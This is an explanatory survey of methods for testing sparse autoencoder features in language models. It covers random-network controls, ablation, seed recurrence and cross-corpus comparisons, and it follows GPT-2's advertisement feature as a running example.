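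*PhysSAE* (2026) applies this kind of control to networks that solve equations from physics. For each equation, the controls include five untrained networks. Every control network gets its own dictionary, and the trained network must exceed the 95th percentile of the controls. The paper also explains why shuffling a concept's values across positions, which takes less compute, fails as a control. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that even a random network preserves, so every concept in the study passed easily. Shuffling a language feature's activations across tokens would have the same flaw, because it would break the link between the feature and particular words. Even an untrained network's feature for "papers" would then look significant.

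The meaning of a pass depends on which random network is the control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing the control to fit the claim. A fully random network shows what the architecture and text can produce by themselves. Randomizing everything except the trained embeddings shows whether the token vectors are enough to produce the feature. A partly trained checkpoint, such as those saved for Pythia, can show when a feature appeared. Comparing a feature only with a step-0 network is an easier test, since Heap and colleagues found that step-0 networks resembled trained ones less than their other random networks did, possibly because training changes the scale of the weights.

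Bloom's feature for the token "c" would probably fail this test. Features like it are most common at the start of a network. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 364 features in Bloom's 12 dictionaries that met a strict definition of responding to one whole word, and 91% of them were in the layer 0 dictionary.

The result for the advertisement feature is harder to guess. A random network could easily have a feature for the word "Advertisement". It is less likely to have one that stays active on the tokens that follow the word, but random attention carries some information from earlier tokens, so someone would need to run the test.

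### Removing a feature and forcing it on

Dictionary training doesn't use any information about what the model does with the activations afterwards. So if a feature active on Arabic script also makes the model more likely to output Arabic script, dictionary training can't have produced that agreement. Bricken and colleagues checked for this agreement in three ways.

The first test used logit weights. For the Arabic feature, most tokens had weights near zero, but a small separate group had much higher weights. This group was mainly Arabic characters and the partial characters from which the model builds them.

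To see how common such agreement is, the researchers gave Claude each feature's explanation and asked whether particular tokens were likely to follow. Half the tokens were ones the feature strongly promoted, and half were random. Median accuracy was 74% for the dictionary's features, 53% for individual neurons and 50% for features of the shuffled model. The shuffled model is a useful check on the method because its output weights are random, so its features had to score at chance (50%).

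Logit weights can overstate a feature's effect. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the feature may be active only where other features have made the tokens it promotes very unlikely. Calculating these weights also treats the model's final rescaling step as linear, which is only approximately true.

Removing the feature, or ablation, avoids these problems. The researchers ran a passage through the model up to the layer in question and subtracted the feature's contribution at every token:

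$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

They then ran the rest of the model and recorded how the probability of each actual next token changed. The rest of the activation stayed the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In one passage where the Arabic feature was active on every token, removing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts. The effect appeared at both strong and moderate activations and was larger when the feature was more active.

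Finally, they held the feature at its highest observed value, which they call pinning, while the model continued a comma-separated list of the numbers from 1 to 10. The continuation was consistent with their interpretation of the feature as one for Arabic script.

A feature passes this kind of test if removing it makes the tokens it supposedly predicts less likely and has little effect on other tokens. Removing it should also do more damage than removing another feature that is active about as often and as strongly. Researchers should name the expected tokens in advance, because in a large vocabulary it is easy to find a few that suit almost any explanation. For the advertisement feature, the natural prediction is that removing it lowers the probability of "Continue" and "RELATED" where news articles break off.

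### How interventions mislead

A feature can pass an intervention test and still be one that an untrained network would have. When Cho, Wu and their co-authors removed single-token features from several models, including GPT-2 small, the model's logit for the token fell by a statistically significant amount in 178 of the 208 layers they tested. This isn't surprising, since a trained model needs information about which token it is reading. An intervention shows that the model uses a direction, but a control is still needed to test whether a dictionary would have found a similar feature in an untrained network.

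Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that is active almost only on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and that predicts the full stop that follows. An untrained network's dictionary could well contain a feature for "pone", which is common in the Pile, but only a trained network could connect it with the full stop.

Many statistically significant effects are small. Across six models, removing a single-token feature for an ordinary noun changed the token's logit by more than 0.1 in only 13% of cases, compared with 58% for numbers and digits.

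If removing a feature has little effect, the model may still use that feature, because it may have more than one way to make the same prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which other parts of a network compensate for the part that researchers removed. Cho and colleagues saw something similar in LlamaScope, a family of dictionaries for Llama models. After they removed a feature, its token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Removing features from two other families of dictionaries had more lasting effects. Split features cause the same problem, since if a dictionary has three features for base64, removing one may do little damage because the other two remain.

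Pinning has a different weakness, because holding a feature at its maximum on every token creates activations that the model may never produce by itself. The resulting text shows what the direction can do, which may differ from what it normally does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related illusion, in which changing part of an activation produces the expected behaviour through a pathway that was not responsible for it before. Removal is less prone to this problem because it only takes away an existing contribution.

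### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues showed in tests on artificial data that dictionaries favour common patterns. They also tested whether standard scores depend on what a dictionary has learned. They used trained language models and made part of the dictionary random, whereas Heap and colleagues had made the language model random and trained the dictionary normally.

They trained dictionaries on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText and compared ordinary ones with three restricted kinds. The first kept the feature directions fixed at random values. The second kept the detectors that determine when features are active fixed. The third, which they call "soft-frozen", let each direction move at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

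In their main comparison, Korznikov and colleagues report that the restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On causal editing, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

The causal-editing test swaps feature activations between two tokens, for example by transferring some of the values for "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still predicts that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone.

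The more detailed results are less uniform than the headline. These are for one common type of dictionary with 160 features active per token:

| Dictionary | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B layer 12 | Causal editing, Gemma-2-2B layer 12 | Causal editing, Gemma-2-2B layer 19 | Causal editing, Llama-3-8B layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Directions within 37° of random | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
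| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

At layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen dictionary matches the fully trained one, while the two with completely fixed parts do clearly worse. At the other two sites, all four dictionaries score close to 0.5, so the test barely distinguishes them. Across all the restricted dictionaries, layers and models, the fully trained version was significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

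The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with any other direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. However, the researchers also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3. The causal editing score fell only to 0.68, even though the variance explained dropped to 0.69. The score evidently depends much less on accurate feature directions than people usually assume when interpreting it.

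This matters for a single feature because causal editing is also an intervention. It differs from removing one feature because the test trains a mask to choose which features to swap, and a large dictionary offers many combinations. A good score may therefore show only that some set of directions can produce the edit. Removing one named feature and predicting which tokens the model will predict less well is a more demanding test, but it needs a similar baseline.

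For the advertisement feature, a researcher could train a dictionary on the same GPT-2 layer with its directions fixed at random, find the feature that best matches ad breaks, and remove that one too. If the damage to "Continue" and "RELATED" is just as large, the researcher can conclude little about the direction that the original dictionary learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new dictionary, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap for each measure separately.

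### A licence feature can pass both tests

If a feature outperforms the untrained networks and removing it has the predicted effect, it probably doesn't belong to class 1, the structure that even an untrained network passes on. These tests can't distinguish the other three classes, because in all of them the model learned something and uses it.

The features that complete "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" could pass a test of whether the model uses them and still be corpus-specific. A random network has not learned which word comes next in a software licence, so it could not reproduce their effects. If the trained model relies on these features to complete the phrase, removing one at the right point should make the next word less likely. The effect might even be cleaner than for a general concept, because a fixed phrase has only one correct continuation. These features are still among the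 clearest candidates for corpus-specific ones, because the model presumably learned the exact wording from copies in the Pile.

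## Repeating the training on the same corpus

A feature that helps the trained model predict text may still be an accident of one training run. Both the model and the dictionary start from random weights, so researchers can repeat either step with a new seed and check whether the feature reappears. Retraining only the dictionary tests whether the feature depends on the dictionary's starting weights, while retraining the model as well tests whether it depends on the model's. Both tests reuse the same corpus, which limits what they can reveal about the corpus's influence on the feature.

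### Measuring whether a feature recurs

Two dictionaries for the same model describe the same activations, so researchers can compare their features' directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, as in Cho's study, but often with a rule that gives every feature its own partner. For two dictionaries of $N$ features, with directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$ of length one, a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ that maximises

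$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

The usual threshold for a match is again 0.7.

Directions from two separately trained models cannot be compared in this way, because training does not determine which direction represents which property. Rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to compensate would leave its predictions almost unchanged but change the direction of every feature.

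*Features of SAEs are universal*, a blog post by an independent researcher, demonstrates the problem using nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. In most layers, one model's dictionary reconstructed another model's activations worse than predicting the average activation every time. After the researcher fitted a rotation to align the two models, the same dictionary explained 85–99% of the variance. The post also reports similarities above 0.9 between the directions of different models, but the random-looking rotation it describes should leave almost no directions aligned. The high similarities could arise if the dictionaries started from the same random weights and changed little in training.

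For separately trained models, the better measure is activation correlation. Researchers run both models on the same text and record the activations of feature $i$ in one dictionary and feature $j$ in the other:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \mu_i)(f'_j - \mu'_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each feature's mean and standard deviation over all tokens. The measure depends only on when and how strongly the features are active, so it doesn't matter how each model arranges its activations.

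### Two models trained on the Pile

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model twice on the Pile, changing only the seed, and called the two models A and B. For each of the 4,096 features in A's dictionary, they found the feature in B's dictionary with the highest activation correlation over about 41 million tokens.

| Feature in model A | Correlation with best match in model B |
|---|---|
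| "pone" in citations | 0.98 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.91 |
| Base64 | 0.85 |
| Median feature | 0.72 |
| Median neuron | 0.46 |

Features therefore recur better than neurons, which is some evidence that a dictionary captures more than the quirks of one network. The 0.72 probably understates how similar the two models are. B's dictionary also used a new seed and activations from different tokens, so the figure combines three sources of disagreement. Some matches may be weak because the dictionaries split the same concept differently.

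The "pone" feature is the best match in the table, but it is also a strong reason not to read too much into the table. It responds to *PLOS ONE* citations such as "pone.0082392", and occasionally to the abbreviations of two sister journals, and is active on 0.02% of tokens. From this, Bricken and colleagues infer that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal, which they take as a sign that the corpus is strongly biased towards science.

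The Pile contains so many of these citations because a seventh of it is biomedical articles from PubMed Central. If it had a tenth as many, the abbreviation would make up around one token in 100,000, probably too few for it to get its own feature in a dictionary of 4,096. The feature is almost identical in both models because they trained on the same science-heavy corpus. A third model trained on the Pile with another seed would presumably have it too, and a model trained on novels would not.

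The logit weights of the two "pone" features are negatively correlated, although both features predict the full stop that follows the abbreviation. This seems to contradict the match, but the correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, and only the full stop has a high weight in both models. The other weights are mostly interference between overlapping directions. Removing this interference would do little to reduce the training loss, because other parts of the model already make those tokens very unlikely after "pone".

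The full stop adds little to the correlation, even if its weight is large in both models. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens whose weights are random, with a standard deviation of 1, and the full stop has a weight of 20 in both models. It adds only about $400/50{,}400$, or 0.008, to the correlation. A slight negative relationship between the two models' weights for the other tokens is enough to make the total negative.

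The same effect explains why the two Arabic features have a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. To avoid it, Bricken and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation at a token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Features with similar activations also tended to be similar on this measure, so they helped predict the same tokens. For these one-layer models, activation correlation is a reasonable guide to both what triggers a feature and what it does.

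### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds

The most thorough comparison of retrained GPT-2 models examines neurons rather than dictionary features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, each trained on the same data from a different seed. It compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens of the Pile.

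The researchers also computed a baseline by mixing the neurons of each comparison layer with a random matrix that acts roughly like a rotation. This keeps the layer's information but spreads it across the neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with any real neuron minus its highest correlation with any mixed one, averaged over the other four models. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

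By this standard, 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small are universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Most of the universal neurons have a clear interpretation. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, and one responds to medical text such as PubMed abstracts. A model could learn about first letters from any English corpus. The medical neuron is more like the "pone" feature, since it may depend on how much medical text the five models shared in training.

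The percentages also depend heavily on the cutoff. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. Three-quarters of the way through, 5.71% of neurons passed the 0.5 cutoff, compared with 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. Overall, more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

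Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. This is surprising, since the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it deserves an independent check. Even if the result holds, it shows only that recurring neurons help predict text, which neurons specific to the corpus would also do.

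### A second dictionary for the same model

Changing only the dictionary's seed replaces many of the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They ran the one-to-one matching twice, once on the detectors and once on the directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

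Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Letting features share a partner left these results almost unchanged, so the strict pairing doesn't explain the low figures. Under the looser rule, Cho's GPT-2 dictionaries shared about 55% of their features across seeds.

The researchers then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature independently had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the other dictionaries, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, of features would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

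Some of the missing features look like obvious traces of the Pile's legal text:

| Feature in the first dictionary | Similarity to its partner in the second |
|---|---|
| Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.10 |
| "The" and other common words in legal text, such as disclaimers and licence terms | 0.27 |
| Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations | 0.44 |

All three features had explanations that predicted their activations well, with scores of 0.85 to 0.91 out of 1. Their partners in the second dictionary responded to unrelated things, such as punctuation. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples because they had good explanations in one dictionary and poor ones in the other, so they aren't typical, but they show that a feature can disappear even when the training text stays the same. If a researcher had changed both the corpus and the seed, the loss of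 the Supreme Court feature would have looked like strong evidence that the feature depended on the corpus.

In an earlier version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Different starting weights lead to different optima.

### Stable and unstable features

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one dictionary, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. In the main setting, about half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

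Unstable features were active on fewer tokens, 0.18% on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to the surface form of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the machine-written explanations of unstable features but only 11.3% of those for stable ones. One unstable feature was active on words that begin with "Tro", while a stable one was active on "so as to" and similar phrases. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

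Unstable features also mattered less to the model. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable ones still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

However, the unstable features together occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they weren't just noise. This region had fewer dimensions than the one occupied by the stable features. The dictionaries seem to divide it differently. For example, one dictionary could cover a three-dimensional region with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another could use $\tfrac13(2,2,-1)$, $\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$ and $\tfrac13(2,-1,2)$. Both sets span the same three dimensions, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. At a similarity threshold of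 0.7, all three features would count as missing.

The researchers reproduced this effect in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features recurred almost every time, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that confining features to a plane can make them unstable, but not that this explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

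The type of dictionary also makes a large difference:

| Dictionary for GPT-2, layer 7 | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% | 86% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 12% | 90% |

Bloom's dictionaries use a sparsity penalty, and the one for layer 9 has about 71 active features per token. If the first row applies to them, most of their features should reappear when the seed changes, and it would be more surprising for the advertisement feature to disappear than it would be in a TopK dictionary.

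Unlike interpretability scores, recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

Training on more data makes more features recur, but not all of them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. In one TopK variant, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off near 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

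### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of computing, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether statistics from a single dictionary could predict which of its features are stable. They trained three TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M-deduped on the Pile and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries. They scored each of six simple statistics by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5.

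Activation frequency scored only 0.610. The best single predictor was crowding (0.816), the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. All six statistics together scored 0.869. After an adjustment for differences in scale, a predictor fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.772 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.823 for one fitted on GPT-2 itself.

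Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had expected. They checked that this wasn't because crowded features have many similar directions to match. Matched features had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation.

This result is another reason not to treat stability as a sign of generality. Text that is common in a corpus can produce a group of closely related features, as base64 did in the larger dictionaries for the one-layer model. Features in such a group would be crowded, and therefore probably stable, even if the group existed only because the corpus contained so much of that text.

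A label based on three seeds is also fairly weak evidence about one feature, because a feature that recurs in half of all runs still has a one-in-four chance of matching both of the other dictionaries. Lim and colleagues, like the researchers in the other two studies of dictionary seeds, gave every dictionary the same text in the same order. Their results show how features depend on the starting weights, but not whether the features would recur with a fresh sample of the same corpus. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Those reports would be more useful if researchers also stated whether the runs used the same text.

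### Recurrence and the corpus

Whether a feature depends on the seed is separate from whether it depends on the corpus, and examples of all four combinations are easy to find. The judgements about corpus dependence in this table are guesses based on the kind of text involved.

| | Recurs with a new seed | Does not recur |
|---|---|---|
| **Probably depends on the corpus** | "pone" in citations | Country names in Supreme Court citations |
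| **Probably does not** | Adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" | Words that begin with "Tro" |

A feature that keeps recurring when training is repeated on the same corpus does not result from the choice of seed, but it may still result from the corpus. Differences in the corpus cannot explain why a feature fails to recur, because all the runs used the same one.

A researcher could use the five retrained GPT-2 small models to test whether the advertisement feature arose by chance from the starting weights. This would involve training a dictionary on each model, which would take about 15 hours in total at Bloom's speed, and looking for features whose activations correlate with those of the original feature. Good matches in all five models would rule out chance, but the feature could still depend on the corpus, because all five learned from the same scraped web pages, with the same ad labels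 between paragraphs.

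## Comparing models trained on different corpora

To find out whether GPT-2's advertisement feature depends on its training corpus, researchers need to compare GPT-2 with a similarly capable model trained on different text. Ideally, the two models would have the same architecture and training procedure, and their corpora would differ in only one kind of text.

### The twin-corpus experiment

To build the twin models, researchers would copy a corpus such as OpenWebText and replace every ad break with ordinary article text of the same length. They would then train one model on each version, with the same architecture, tokenizer, starting weights and order of documents. The two versions would differ little, because GPT-2's advertisement feature would be active on only about 3 million tokens in a corpus the size of WebText. The twins should therefore be equally good at almost everything unrelated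 to ad breaks.

Each twin model needs its own dictionary, and researchers should train both dictionaries on the same text, including ad breaks. Even the twin that never trained on an ad break may then have a feature for "Advertisement". The activations of the two models' "Advertisement" features would correlate well, although only one model had learned what follows an ad break. Removing each feature and measuring the change in that model's predictions of "Continue" and "RELATED" would show this difference.

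| Result in the twin trained without ad breaks | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No feature matches | The feature depends on ad breaks in the model's corpus |
| A feature matches, but removing it doesn't affect the words that follow an ad break | The dictionary's corpus produced the match |
| A broader feature responds to interruptions of all kinds | The model's corpus set the level of detail |
| A feature matches and has the same effect | The feature doesn't depend on ad breaks in the model's corpus |

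The text used for matching must contain plenty of ad breaks, because a feature that never activates can't be matched by correlation. Many features disappear when only the seed changes, so the experiment needs several pairs of twin models, plus control pairs that share a corpus and differ only in their seeds. Additional corpora with ad breaks at a tenth of the normal rate and at ten times that rate would show how much exposure the feature requires.

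Two studies each have part of this design. In the Pythia pronoun experiment, Biderman and colleagues changed one property of the text and held the rest of the training fixed, but measured behaviour, not features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), Gupte, Cai and colleagues examined dictionaries, but changed all of the text at once. They continued training Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds. In one series, each round used only text written by the previous round's model. In the control series, each round used a fresh portion of the Pile with copyrighted material removed, with the same number of tokens and training steps.

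After five rounds, the Pythia model trained on generated text had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control on real text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.) For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46. Pythia's original dictionary became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of the models trained on generated text. Fine-tuning the dictionary on each new model largely repaired the reconstruction, but classifiers that used only the best one, two or five features still performed worse than in the control. Classifiers that used every feature recovered.

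This comparison is far less controlled than the twin experiment, because both series began from a model already trained on real text, they ended with unequal skill, and no single pattern separates their corpora. Still, the result suggests that matching features one by one can mislead, since in Pythia the information had spread over more features without disappearing. If the advertisement feature were missing from a twin's dictionary, researchers should check whether a classifier that uses all of the twin's features can still detect ad breaks.

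### Pythia with and without duplicates

The nearest natural experiment is the pair of Pythia models at each size, one trained on the Pile and one on the deduplicated Pile. The deduplicated models went through their smaller corpus about 1.45 times. The table shows how often a document came up in each model's training:

| Copies in the Pile | Approximate times in Pythia's training | Approximate times in deduplicated Pythia's training |
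|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.45 |

These figures assume that deduplication left one copy of each document. The contrast is strong only for documents that had many copies before deduplication. For a document that had only one, the deduplicated model had about 45% more exposure.

Researchers could partly separate the effect of repetition from the confounding extra half pass by comparing how well the two models' features match separately for documents with one, ten and a thousand copies. An effect of repetition should grow with the number of copies, while the extra half pass increases exposure to all the remaining text by the same proportion.

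Deduplication probably also changed the mix of sources. The Pile deliberately repeats most of its components, and keeping only one copy of each would leave about 66% of its bytes. The deduplicated corpus has a little under 69% of the original's tokens, so these repeats may account for most of what EleutherAI removed. If so, PubMed Central's share fell from 14.4% to about 11%, while GitHub's rose from 7.6% to between 11% and 12%. A stronger feature for code in the deduplicated model could then come from the larger share of code.

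Some of the best candidates for corpus-specific features would probably appear in both models. PubMed Central is still large enough to support the "pone" feature, and the licence phrase should remain because removing near-identical documents doesn't remove headers that different documents share. Comparing the two models is better suited to studying features for whole documents that occur many times, such as program-generated settings files.

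Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel's work on repeated text suggests that the original Pythia models should reproduce documents repeated in their training data much more readily than the deduplicated models, but a difference in memorisation would not show that their features differ.

The dictionaries for a direct comparison already exist. Li lists public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Pythia-70M-deduped at layers 3 and 4, all with the same size and sparsity. They leave similar shares of the variance unexplained: 12.5% and 14.8% for the original model, and 12.6% and 16.4% for the deduplicated one. Li used them to study how a change to one feature affects the next layer, which doesn't require matching features between the two models.

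Researchers could match the two models' features with little compute, since both models use the same tokenizer. Interpreting the result would take more work, since Li notes that no public release includes a second training seed. Researchers would have to train more dictionaries to find out how many mismatches are due to chance. They should also train new dictionaries for both models on the same text. They could use the nine Pythia-70M models from *Features of SAEs are universal* to measure how much features vary with the model's seed.

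### Same corpus, different architecture

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) almost reverses the twin-corpus experiment, changing the architecture and keeping the corpus. It compares Pythia-160M, which uses attention, with Mamba-130M, which carries a running state through the text instead. Both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features for every layer of each model, ran both models on a million tokens of OpenWebText, and found the Mamba feature with the highest activation correlation for each Pythia feature.

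Pythia's features matched their closest counterparts in Mamba with an average score of 0.74. The average was 0.76 for a second Pythia model with a different seed, and 0.81 for a second set of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average only slightly more than changing the model seed did. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.95.

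The best matches were mostly simple features that activate on one word, prefix or punctuation mark. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples. A cutoff of 0.95 would therefore favour the single-token features that even untrained networks can have.

Both models learned from the Pile, so these results don't show whether a feature is general or comes from the Pile. Mamba presumably has a "pone" feature too. The same method would be more informative with two models that share a tokenizer but not a corpus. Land and Bartolo's study of glitch tokens includes two such pairs, GPT-2 XL with GPT-J and Pythia with OLMo. Neither pair would give a clean comparison. For example, GPT-J is much larger than GPT-2 XL, and their corpora overlap.

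*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) also compared models that share a tokenizer, but mostly within families: two sizes of Pythia, several Gemma models, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. The two Pythia models share a corpus. Each of the other families comes from one developer, so the training text within each family probably overlaps heavily.

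After pairing features by activation correlation, the researchers tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models' activation spaces. Their main score measures how well linear transformations can align the two sets of feature directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, calendar features scored 0.65 and emotion features 0.83, compared with 0.07 and 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, country features scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs.

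The method is poorly suited to finding corpus-specific features. Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs whose top tokens were spaces, new lines, punctuation or end-of-text markers, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their top five tokens. After also removing cases where several features had the same partner, they typically kept about 20% of the pairs. These filters would remove many features for page layout and document boundaries. The Pythia comparison also used only 30,000 tokens of text, so a feature as rare as GPT-2's "Continue reading" feature would be active on about two of them.

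### Aligning different tokenizers

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens. One may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" followed by "9", so their activations don't line up token by token. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) lengthens a window of tokens in each model until both windows contain the same text. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends this procedure to four models and keeps each model's activation at the last token of its window. In the text used for *SharedSAE*, 93% of windows contained just one token from each model.

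Alignment works less well on some of the text that matters most for finding corpus-specific features. Ognev and colleagues skip tokens that consist only of white space, ignore capitalisation when they compare windows, and abandon the rest of a passage if a window grows beyond 16 tokens. On FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational quality, only nine of about 11,500 passages failed, but two of those failed on long runs of digits in DOIs, the identifiers of journal articles. Text full of base64, indentation or serial numbers would probably lose more.

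### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues used this alignment to train one dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model has its own encoder and its own direction for every feature.

During training, all four models use the same set of active features at each point in the text. Half the time, the encoders choose this set together, after a rescaling that keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model's encoder chooses for all four, which trains the dictionary to work later with only one model. The loss includes each model's own reconstruction error and the error from using one model's feature activations to reconstruct another model's activation.

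With features selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. The median correlation between a feature's activations in two models was 0.785. When the researchers trained separate dictionaries and matched their features afterwards, the median was 0.428.

To measure how many models use a feature, the researchers counted the tokens $n_m$ on which each model $m$ selects it by itself and calculated

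$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

The result ranges from 1, if only one model selects the feature, to 4, if all four select it equally often. A feature selected 1,000 times by one model and 100 times by each of the others scores about 1.6. The observed value was 3.88, but matching features at random among those with similar frequencies gave 3.65. The measure doesn't show whether two models select a feature on the same tokens, so a high value is weak evidence that they share a concept. The correlation is more informative because random matching gave a correlation of about zero.

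The training objective produces some of this agreement. In an earlier, smaller run, removing the loss term for reconstructing one model from another lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Even without that term, training favored agreement because the four models had to use the same set of features.

In another test, the researchers trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the fourth model reached 97.9% of the explained variance it had with a separately trained dictionary, and its correlation with the others was 0.785. A dictionary made without a model can therefore describe that model well, but this doesn't establish that the model would have produced the same features by itself, since its encoder learned to use existing ones.

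The researchers had a language model label 90 features separately from each model's examples, and for 88 of them all four labels named the same concept. But they had chosen the features partly for their high correlation between models. They also increased each feature's activation and compared the 30 tokens it promoted most in each model. The median overlap was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. So features that respond to the same text can have fairly different effects on prediction.

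Very few features seemed specific to one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features looked model-specific, but only 305 still did in a sample of 100,000 tokens. After further checks, the researchers found 24 that responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

Training a dictionary shared by four models strongly favors features that help reconstruct all four, so the dictionary doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many features depend on a corpus. At the same frequency and benefit per token, a feature that helps reconstruct only one model reduces the total error by a quarter as much as one that helps with all four. Leaving out such features would barely lower the average explained variance, since rare features contribute little to it.

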